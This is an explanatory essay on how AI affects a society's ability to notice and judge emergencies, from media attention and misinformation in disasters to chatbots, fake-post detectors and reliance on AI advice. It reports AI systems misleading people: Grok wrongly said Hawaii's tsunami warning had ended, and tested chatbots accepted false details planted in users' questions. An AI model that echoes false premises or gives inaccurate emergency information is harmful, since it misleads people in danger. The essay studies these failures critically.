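In a simulation with five equally weighted indicators, 10,000 random draws gave a kurtosis of 2.94. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. When one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each, the kurtosis was 5.65, with more tiny changes and more huge ones. Changes in US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 follow this second pattern, as do budget changes in several other countries.

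Budget data record what a government does, but not the information it receives. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) measured both in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, comparing front-page stories in the New York Times with hearings in Congress from 1996 to 2006. More stories on a subject led to more hearings, and each extra story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a sudden surge in coverage. They argue that politicians ignore most signals to save time, then rush to catch up with one another when they realise they have neglected something.

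Coverage also reflects real events, so Congress may have been reacting partly to the events themselves. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone with an early warning, because a danger is easiest to deal with while it is still too small to cause a media storm. An illness with eleven patients in three towns, for example, would probably not make the front page.

### Public topics come and go faster

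The public's attention also seems to move on sooner than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags (topic labels) on Twitter in every hour from 2013 to 2016. A hashtag that reached the top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags' peak popularity stayed about the same, but they rose and fell faster.

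The researchers found similar changes in books over a century, in cinema ticket sales over four decades, and in Google searches and Reddit comments. They found almost no change in visits to Wikipedia or in citations of scientific papers, possibly because people use these to look things up more than to keep up with what is popular.

To explain the change, they adapted a model from ecology in which species compete for food. Here topics compete for attention:

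*growth of a topic = posting rate × current posts × (1 − boredom with the topic − competition from other topics)*

People get bored with a topic as they read about it, and sooner if they read faster. When the researchers raised the rates of posting and reading together and changed nothing else, the simulated topics rose and fell faster but peaked at the same height, much as real topics did on Twitter. Over the same years, the number of tweets with top hashtags doubled from about two million a week to four million. More content is therefore a plausible cause of the speedup, although the simulation's good fit does not rule out others, such as changes to Twitter's design.

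If people lost interest quickly, a food recall that has to stay in the news for three weeks would be less effective. This loss of interest would matter less for detecting the outbreak behind the recall, because epidemiologists rely on case reports and databases, which are more like Wikipedia than Twitter.

### Three ways AI could distract

AI makes text, images and video cheaper to produce, so more content competes for attention. The evidence from Twitter supports this only indirectly, because all of it predates ChatGPT. In the model, people also read faster as they posted more. But AI can greatly increase the number of posts without giving people more time to read them, and nobody knows whether attention would behave the same way then.

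AI also runs the *feeds tuned to engagement* on social media, which select whatever will keep each user looking. An experiment during the 2020 US election campaign provides direct evidence that feeds affect attention. Researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in order of time. These users spent much less time on the platforms than users with the usual feeds, but saw more political posts. The experiment did not test whether the usual feeds also make people miss warnings of an emergency.

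*False alarms* could wear down people's vigilance. Suppose that software checks 1,000 clusters of illness a week for a health agency and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The agency then gets about 520 false alarms a year, perhaps alongside two real outbreaks. Staff who have found nothing behind the last 200 alerts will not hurry to open the next one. Outsiders could also use AI to fabricate reports of emergencies, which would add to the false alarms. How far people stop listening is uncertain, and research on American tornado warnings has produced mixed results on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

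Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that AI increases the volume and complexity of what people, institutions and governments have to deal with, until they can no longer make sound decisions. In Lahlou's account, overloaded governments then regulate AI badly, which adds to the overload. Lahlou concludes that society must reduce overload before it can manage the dangers of advanced AI.

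This argument is strongest on oversight. If a law requires officials to check the decisions of automated systems, each added system gives them more to check with the same limited attention. Lahlou cites research in which human oversight of algorithms failed for this kind of reason.

The rest is less convincing. Lahlou uses "overload" to mean too much information, fear of unemployment, and a loss of meaning as machines take on creative work. These may all be bad for people, but they do not obviously draw on the same limited resource, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the others. The paper has no measure of overload and no new data, so it cannot show that overload has risen or that governments are near a limit.

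Some of its examples are also weak. It relies on filter bubbles, a fear that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider overstated, and on Cambridge Analytica's supposed role in the Brexit referendum. Britain's data regulator later found that the company had hardly been involved. The argument is best read as a hypothesis about how several problems might reinforce one another.

Lahlou also thinks that AI could reduce overload by filtering and summarising information. That is true of some tools, and Simon's test is a good way to tell which. But filters can also remove important warnings. The software that flagged the satellite's ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors screened out evidence of the ozone hole.

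### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Warnings about AI might themselves be a distraction. In 2023, many scientists and company leaders warned that AI could cause human extinction, and critics replied that these warnings drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes an editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about an "AI doomsday". A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024).

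Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments on 10,800 members of the public, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

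Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

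As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually treated as evidence of a real effect.

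| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
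| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This fall would support the critics if it were reliable, but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

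This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because the main results measure concern, not attention. Asking people to rate algorithmic bias draws their attention to it. Somebody who spends an evening reading about extinction may read nothing about bias and still rate it as a serious problem when asked. Sisco and colleagues found a similar pattern during COVID-19, when people paid less attention to climate change but remained concerned about it. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics were worried about months of coverage.

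Critics also worried about legislators, journalists and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. These people have to choose between risks even when they rate both as very serious. For example, a committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, so it could still do so in some settings.

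Events in 2023 suggest that whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms depends on the setting. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risks covered topics related to existential risk. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. A proper test would count hearings, bills and grants on each kind of risk before and after a surge of warnings about extinction, much as Walgrave and colleagues did with front pages.

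### AI as an early warning

AI can also help people notice a danger sooner, for example in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. That could let a coastal town move hospital patients in daylight and before the roads fill up. The company has released the model for others to use.

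Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September an AI model had predicted the paths of the year's Atlantic and Pacific storms better than any other publicly available model. It was also more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts.

Hurricane Isaias was a harder test of DeepMind's model in October. Conventional models at first forecast landfall in southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. A correct early forecast also spares people outside the storm's path a false alarm. The Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025, so in this case a public institution adapted quickly.

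In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) warns that AI hurricane models vary in quality, so an agency that bought the wrong one could be worse off than before.

AI is also unusually well suited to forecasting hurricanes. It can learn from decades of records, satellites watch each storm, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. An agency already has the job of following the forecasts and warning the public. AI would have few or none of these advantages in detecting a new disease or a dangerous new technology. It might still spot an odd cluster of paralysed patients, but it would have far fewer past cases to learn from and would probably raise more false alarms for every real one.

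### How to tell whether noticing is getting worse

To check whether a society is getting worse at noticing danger, an observer could start by tracking *warnings issued but not discussed*. They would list formal warnings from bodies such as health agencies and scientific academies, then count how many led to a hearing, a ministerial statement or substantial news coverage within, say, sixty days. If AI helps these bodies issue twice as many warnings, the share discussed could halve even if the number discussed stays the same. The observer should therefore track both the number and the share, and check whether the most serious warnings are still discussed.

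Another measure is the *time from first warning to first official action*. The United States took about five years from the chemists' warning in 1974 to ban CFCs in most spray cans. Only part of a delay like that comes from failing to notice the danger, so it helps to record when an official with the power to act first read the warning, when a legislature or cabinet first discussed it, and when the government first acted. A long wait before anyone reads the warning suggests a problem of attention. If ministers discuss it within a week but then do nothing for two years, the delay has another cause.

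Hindsight easily distorts both measures. People forget the ignored warnings that never came true, so a list drawn up after a disaster will make almost any government look inattentive. The list has to start before anyone knows which warnings are right. It also has to include the false ones, because otherwise a government that reacted to every rumour would score very well.

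## Establishing the facts: false content and slow checking

Once somebody notices that the eleven botulism patients are connected, investigators have to work out what happened to them while other people offer their own explanations. Suppose that on Monday afternoon an anonymous account posts a fake video of patients on ventilators in a fourth town, which took ten minutes to make with an AI tool. To check it, an investigator has to identify the hospital, ring it and wait for a doctor who is free to talk. If that takes two hours, checking the video takes twelve times as long as making it did, and the investigator spends none of that time looking for the sauce.

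Inventing a rumour was faster than checking one long before AI. AI can now add what looks like supporting evidence, such as footage, a doctor's voice and the right street names, in several languages. But checkers have to refute a fake only once, however many people copy it, so twenty different videos take more work to check than a hundred copies of one. Speed also matters more in some emergencies than in others. A check that takes two hours is fast enough for a product recall that will last three weeks, but too slow for a tsunami that will arrive in forty minutes.

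On the evening of 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts after an earthquake off Russia. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-made videos of giant waves that appeared within minutes, many of which drew millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers responded. Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, also wrongly told some users that Hawaii's warning had ended. This was probably more dangerous than the videos, which might at least have led people to evacuate sooner. The real waves did little damage outside Russia, so this case can't show how many people such content would have misled in a deadly tsunami.

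Some fakes are much easier to check than others. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. When someone fakes a video of a politician's speech, checkers can often find the real footage that the forger altered. A faked audio clip may have no such original, specialists' tools may be inconclusive, and the voice could belong to a skilled human impersonator. Visible mistakes, such as a soldier with three hands, are still the most common sign of a fake, but checkers find them less often than they did three years ago.

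### The first hours

Rumours spread most easily before officials know much. People in a disaster need facts urgently but have almost no way to get reliable ones, as the emergency management researcher Amber Silver explains in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026). The damage from the disaster itself cuts off the supply of information.

Rutherford County in North Carolina had this problem when Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) describes how the county asked Kerry Giles, who ran its public transport, to answer press calls and tell residents about rescues and supplies. A tree had fallen on her house and others blocked her way out. Within hours, emergency operators had more than 500 requests to find missing people, many of whom couldn't call home because of fallen phone masts and power cuts. A post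 claiming that a whole village had drowned would have been hard to contradict that day, whether or not AI was involved.

Officials may also know something they cannot share. Police may hold back details to protect a trial, and a health agency may wait for a laboratory result to avoid accusing the wrong company. These are often good reasons, but people keep looking for an explanation in the meantime.

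### Real evidence dismissed as fake

When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. In the botulism case, a worker might film dirty jars on the sauce maker's production line, and the company might reply that the video is AI-generated. Two days of doubt could be enough to delay a recall, even if the company didn't convince everyone.

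President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell ill in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When the government released a video of his New Year address, he looked stiff and strange, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers who cited the address as a reason to doubt his fitness tried to seize power and failed. Analysts who later examined the video found no evidence of forgery. Deepfakes deserve little of the blame for the coup attempt, since the president really was ill and his officials had been evasive about it.

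The best test of the liar's dividend is a set of experiments that the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Politicians gained support by falsely calling a story about a scandal misinformation when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. AI video was much less convincing then, so false denials of real video may work better now. The experiments also dealt with political scandals, where the public can wait weeks for the truth to come out.

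General distrust can do harm even when no liar exploits it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a four-country survey in which people who felt deliberately misled were less willing to follow COVID-19 guidelines. They also cite American research in which alarmist talk about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy. An official who warns the public that any video might be fake could therefore make a real warning less effective.

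### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls and injured ten other people, PoliticsHome reports. That evening police said they had arrested a 17-year-old born in Cardiff but did not name him. Social media users soon gave him an invented, foreign-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. A website that looked like a news channel repeated the story.

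Police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked officers and a mosque in Southport. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to identify Rudakubana, but riots continued around the country until 7 August. Some rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee attributed the unrest partly to false claims about the killings.

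Generative AI played only a small part in this. People circulated some AI-made anti-Muslim images, but making up a name and a boat journey did not require AI. Recommendation algorithms, an older kind of AI, probably mattered more. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said the riots showed how such algorithms can spread divisive stories in a crisis. It also called the social media companies' response "uneven". The companies chose how their feeds worked and how quickly to remove illegal posts. Users invented and spread the story, and rioters decided to attack people.

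Officials contributed by saying little. The Independent's *Southport riot police were held back by ‘outdated’ social media laws* (2025) reports that members of Parliament who investigated the riots thought limits on what police can disclose about a crime had stopped officers from countering false claims. But the riots went on for six days after the press could publish the suspect's real name. Some people may not have heard the correction or believed it. Others were probably angry about immigration in general, and the suspect's birthplace would not have changed their minds. Earlier disclosure might have prevented some of the violence, but it is unlikely to have prevented all of it.

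The same parliamentary committee treated generative AI mainly as a future danger. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that the technology could make the next such crisis worse. By May 2026, MPs were again asking for changes to the law, which the government was resisting.

### Rumours in American disasters

The wildfires on Maui in August 2023 killed more than 100 people and destroyed nearly 2,000 homes. They began when a broken power pole sparked against dry plants on a windy day. Thousands of people shared posts claiming that the government had started them with an energy weapon, perhaps to clear land for a railway or a "smart city". Bittle reports that well-known right-wing activists spread the story, and that accounts linked to China blamed a "weather weapon". Microsoft researchers thought some of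 the pictures in the Chinese campaign were AI-generated, but people had invented the rumour, and famous people with large audiences had passed it on.

Another rumour was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. This rumour could have done more practical harm than the one about an energy weapon, because anyone who believed it had a reason not to apply. It also frightened a community whose ancestors had lost land under colonial rule. Nobody knows how many people went without help as a result.

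After Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 230 people, politicians were among the main sources of falsehoods. Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, falsely claimed that the government was withholding aid from Republicans. Another false claim was that FEMA had spent its disaster money on migrants, for whom Congress had set money aside separately. New Lines Magazine traces this claim from an advocacy group to Elon Musk, who shared the group's posts on 1 October, and then to several Republican members of Congress.

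On 2 October, a post on X claimed that officials had met to discuss seizing the village of Chimney Rock. More than 2.5 million people read it, according to PolitiFact. The county government and FEMA denied such claims the next day, which was quick for a county with broken roads and phone lines. Chuck Edwards, the area's Republican congressman, also corrected several of his own party's stories.

AI-generated content circulated too. The best-known example was a picture of a crying girl with a puppy in a boat. Some people kept defending it after learning it was fake, because they thought it expressed something true about the government, so faster detection would not have changed their minds.

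The NZ Herald reports that the county's sheriff spent days denying rumours that people were bulldozing bodies or selling off land for lithium. In October, FEMA briefly stopped sending staff door to door in parts of North Carolina because of threats against them. Federal officials had heard that truckloads of armed militia were hunting for FEMA workers, but the sheriff's office found one armed man acting alone. The unchecked report among officials slowed the delivery of aid.

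Emergency managers now have more problems to handle and, in many places, fewer staff. Bittle's 2026 report lists generative AI as one of these problems, along with government staff cuts, politicians who misrepresent disasters, and social media companies that have stopped most fact-checking. However, Long reports that officials in western North Carolina think they are better prepared for rumours than they were two years ago.

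A scare in November 2026 shows that people can start a rumour with very little fabrication. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes how TikTok users combined real, unrelated events in the United States to predict a 90-day blackout starting on 17 November. Microsoft services failed, aviation officials grounded flights across the country, several banks had technical trouble, and FEMA had scheduled a routine test of the national alert system for that day.

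Somebody then altered footage of President Trump at a news conference so that he seemed to announce the blackout. Briceño had exposed the video by the day before the supposed blackout, in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* (2026). The account that posted it was also promoting cryptocurrency. It is not clear whether the forger used AI, as simple editing may have been enough. Joseph Uscinski, who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that most conspiracy theories fade with the news and that a viral post does not prove many people believe it.

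### How much false content comes from AI

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected 112 fact checks, published by Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026, that raised the possibility of AI involvement. The checkers said unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 cases, and called it almost certain, or nearly so, in another 13. In the other 66, they used weaker language or did not assess how likely it was.

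Confirmed and suspected AI content made up 24 percent of Full Fact's checks in this period, up from 8 percent a year earlier, but about three quarters of the checks still involved no suspected AI. If the 112 cases are the whole 24 percent, Full Fact published about 470 checks, and the 33 confirmed cases are about 7 percent of them. The true share of AI content is then between about 7 and 24 percent, unless the checkers missed some fakes.

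The researchers then asked whether each claim could lead to a specific harm, such as a riot, a financial loss or damage to someone's health. They judged that 46 of the 112 had substantial potential to do so. The others had little or none, most often because there was evidence that too few people believed them (24 cases), because the topic was trivial (19) or because the claim was only slightly inaccurate (17). In the remaining few cases, believers lacked the means or the motive to act on the claim.

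The researchers judged potential harm and did not count actual injuries or losses. Fact-checkers also choose claims that seem worth checking, so the cases are not a random sample of what people see. Most of the cases concerned politics, not emergencies. In an emergency, more people have the means and a motive to act immediately, so a similar fake might do more harm.

Researchers could measure how falsehoods affect an emergency response by recording when each important falsehood first appeared, when an official first corrected it, and how many people saw it in between. They would also have to ask responders whether the falsehood changed where they sent people or supplies. Comparing falsehoods that used AI with similar ones that did not would roughly show how much difference AI made. The known cases so far suggest that AI has made some rumours more vivid, but that none of the worst ones depended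 on it.

### Asking a chatbot what has happened

Many people now check a rumour by asking a chatbot. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well this works. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's reports from six regional BBC news services into 150 multiple-choice questions, 25 per service. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on.

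Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6 percent. GPT-5 scored 85 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 percent. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten about events a few hours old is an improvement for somebody who would otherwise rely on a stranger's post.

The scores were lower under more realistic conditions. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percent when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages, and the chatbots often relied on English-language sources that gave different details. More than 70 percent of all errors came from failing to find the right source. When a chatbot found the right source, its answer was usually correct.

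The most worrying result is that chatbots do much worse when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues took real events and changed a detail in the question, as a user might after misremembering the news. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on accurate questions scored 19 to 70 percent on the altered ones. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. In the botulism case, a frightened user who had seen the fake video would probably ask which hospital is treating the victims in the fourth town, rather than whether there are any, and a chatbot might name a hospital.

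Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test and may do better. But the test was easier than an emergency in one respect, because a BBC journalist had already published every answer. In the first hours of an outbreak, there may be no correct source to find, however well a model searches.

### Detectors and calls for help

Posts from the scene can save lives. Rescuers used messages from the public to map needs after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and people stranded by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 posted their addresses online. AI can find requests for help among thousands of other posts. But if someone falsely reports a family stranded on a roof, the software might send a boat to the wrong street.

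Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether a detector placed in front of these systems could remove AI-written posts. They took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters and made three more versions of each. For the first, an AI model corrected only spelling and grammar. For the second, a model wrote a new post from the same facts, and for the third, it added fear, sadness, anger or hope to that new post. This produced 12,000 short texts, half by people (counting the corrected posts) and half by AI.

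The standard measure of a detector is the probability that it scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fourteen general-purpose setups, including AI models asked directly who wrote each post, ranged from 0.402 to 0.517 on this measure. When Zhou and Zhan adjusted them to flag only about 5 percent of human posts, the best one caught 3.6 percent of the AI posts. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0 percent of AI posts and 37.8 percent of human ones.

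Retraining part of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but much of that gain came from superficial traces of how the researchers had made the texts. On the narrower task of telling original human posts from factual AI ones, the retrained detector scored 0.733, while a simple program that used only seven features, such as length, hashtags and links, scored 0.784. When Zhou and Zhan removed such traces from the texts and repeated the retraining, the detector's score on that task fell to 0.594. The AI texts came from one small model, so detectors might do better or worse on texts from other models.

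Even a good detector of fabricated posts would flag many genuine ones. Suppose an emergency centre receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are fabricated and 9,500 are genuine. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine posts will flag 450 fakes and 950 genuine posts, so 68 percent of the flagged posts are genuine. If one genuine post in fifty is a call for help, deleting everything flagged would remove about 19 calls for help.

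The table compares this invented detector with two versions of OSM-Det, assuming for simplicity that AI wrote all the fakes and people wrote all the genuine posts.

| Detector | Fakes flagged (of 500) | Genuine posts flagged (of 9,500) | Share of flagged posts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| OSM-Det as released | 195 | 3,591 | 95% |
| OSM-Det retrained on disaster posts | 141 | 161 | 53% |

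The retrained version flags few genuine posts, but it misses 359 of the 500 fakes. A detector's flags are also least reliable when fakes are rare, which is probably the usual situation. With the invented detector, 90 percent of flagged posts would be fake if fakes made up half of all posts, but only half would be fake if they made up 10 percent.

A centre could use the flags to decide which posts need a second look. At five minutes each, checking the 1,400 flagged posts would take about 117 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. This would save time if the centre acted on the other posts in the meantime and checked urgent calls first.

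A more basic problem is that these detectors test whether AI wrote a post, not whether the post is true. The AI posts in CrisisFake were meant to be accurate. A detector could flag a trapped person's truthful plea for help because AI translated it, and pass a lie that someone typed by hand. Zhou and Zhan recommend judging a report by whether other evidence supports it, such as a second caller, a photograph from the same street or a known sender.

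### What officials can do

A food agency that suspects the sauce on Monday could wait for laboratory results before saying anything. Waiting protects the manufacturer if the suspicion is wrong, but it leaves several days for other explanations to spread. The agency could instead announce immediately that nine of the eleven patients remember eating the sauce, that tests are under way, that people should not open their jars until the results are in, and that it will give an update at six o'clock each evening.

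Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Experiments by psychologists at Cambridge, including one on the BBC News website, suggest that giving a range around a number lowers trust only slightly, while vague words about uncertainty lower it more. Speaking early therefore seems better when the precaution is easy to take and to reverse, like leaving a jar unopened. Naming a suspected poisoner is riskier, because a mistake could lead to an attack on an innocent person.

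Labels on AI content have limited use because they show how an image was made, not whether it is accurate. An accurate AI-made flood map gets a label, while an old photograph with a false caption does not. Missing labels can also mislead people. Psychologists have found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people become more likely to believe false headlines that have no warning.

*Provenance* tools record where content came from. A standard called C2PA lets a camera or editing program attach a secure record of who made a picture and how they changed it. Google's SynthID instead puts an invisible watermark into content from its AI tools. In May 2026 Google announced partnerships to extend SynthID to OpenAI and Nvidia. Full Fact already uses such watermarks in its checks.

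A watermark can show that a video is fake, but a missing watermark shows very little, because forgers can use tools that don't add one. Signed records may be more useful for proving that something is real. If the food agency signs its own footage of the factory, the manufacturer will find it harder to claim that it is AI-generated. This partly addresses the liar's dividend, though Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that few members of the public understand or use these tools. Journalists would have to check the records and tell everyone else what they found.

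AI could also help officials write warnings. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated train derailment alert that tells people in an "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols", meaning that poisonous gas is leaking and people in the area should stay indoors. A chatbot can rewrite this in plain language and translate it into ten other languages in less than a minute. Snair runs an AI start-up in this field, but emergency managers commonly complain about jargon.

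A University of Texas team found that people often rated AI-written messages as more credible than human-written ones (Texas Connect, 2025). This could help an agency that has correct information, but it could also make people more likely to believe incorrect messages, including those from forgers using the same chatbots.

In October 2026, before Hurricane Isaias, an emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of the threat to the coast. The manager published a picture of a dangerous jet of wind that was not meteorologically accurate (Bittle 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). Most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts think many use it anyway. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule they can follow, because nobody reviews AI work that staff aren't supposed to produce.

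A sensible rule would let AI reword facts but not supply them. A person would enter the danger, the place, the time and what people should do, then check all four in the finished alert and in each translation. Chatbots that answer the public directly need more testing, because nobody reads each answer before it goes out. After California's fire agency launched one, LAist advised readers not to ask it about evacuation orders. Experts told LAist that an agency should decide how well a chatbot must perform before choosing a supplier, and should ideally have someone independent set the test.

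## Judging the evidence: stress, reliance on AI advice and shared errors

By Monday evening, officials in the botulism case still have no laboratory result, and two of the eleven patients don't remember eating the sauce. The officials must judge whether these two forgot or the sauce isn't the source. A tired team that has already drafted the recall notice will be tempted to assume the patients forgot.

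### How crises distort judgement without AI

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people, groups and organisations all respond to a serious threat in much the same way. They take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to a few people at the top. Both changes lead them to rely on what they already know best. This *threat rigidity* can help when the threat is familiar, as when a fire crew follows its drill at an ordinary house fire, but it does harm when the threat is new and the drill is wrong.

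Staw and colleagues based this argument on earlier research and collected no new data. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work that followed and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats make people rigid, and under what conditions. Training may reduce this rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends the training methods of airline crews, who practise speaking up when a captain is making a mistake.

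The psychologist Irving Janis described a related failure in 1972, *groupthink*, in which members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. His best-known example was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers supported even though some had private doubts.

The evidence for groupthink is disputed. Janis and two colleagues later scored 19 international crises and found worse outcomes where the decision-making had more faults. But the scores relied on historians' accounts, and historians may judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. In laboratory experiments, close-knit groups have not consistently made worse decisions. There is better evidence that a leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion.

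Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one member knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and they had to combine it to identify the right candidate. Just 32.6 percent of the groups that worked without help agreed on that candidate.

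The stress of time pressure leads people to consider less evidence and makes it harder for them to give up their first explanation. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook an airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's computer system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output. The people on board might have survived if the crew had made better use of the system's advice.

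### How AI advice reaches a crisis team

Armed forces have gone furthest in using AI during emergencies. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only twenty people to identify targets using an AI system called Maven, while a similar unit in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to get. Commanders could use the time saved to think harder about each decision, or to make more decisions.

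Officials in a food agency will probably get AI advice less formally. One might ask a chatbot to summarise the eleven case notes, another might use one to list possible causes, and a third might have one draft the minister's briefing. A search engine may also show an AI-written answer that nobody asked for. The minister may not know that AI was involved. If the summary leaves out the two patients who don't remember eating the sauce, everyone who relies on it will think the case is simpler than it is.

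### Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

Offloading a mental task is often sensible. An epidemiologist who lets software count the cases has more time to think about what the count means. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish such offloading from *cognitive surrender*, in which a person accepts an AI model's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement.

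In one experiment, researchers gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who had the chatbot available solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles it was set to get right and 31.5 percent of those it was set to get wrong. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they accepted that answer about four times in five. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent.

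In these results, even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy, to about 51 percent. If people had used it the same way regardless of its reliability, it would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. It did harm on the puzzles it got wrong. A crisis may produce more such errors than routine work does, because an AI model has fewer similar cases to learn from.

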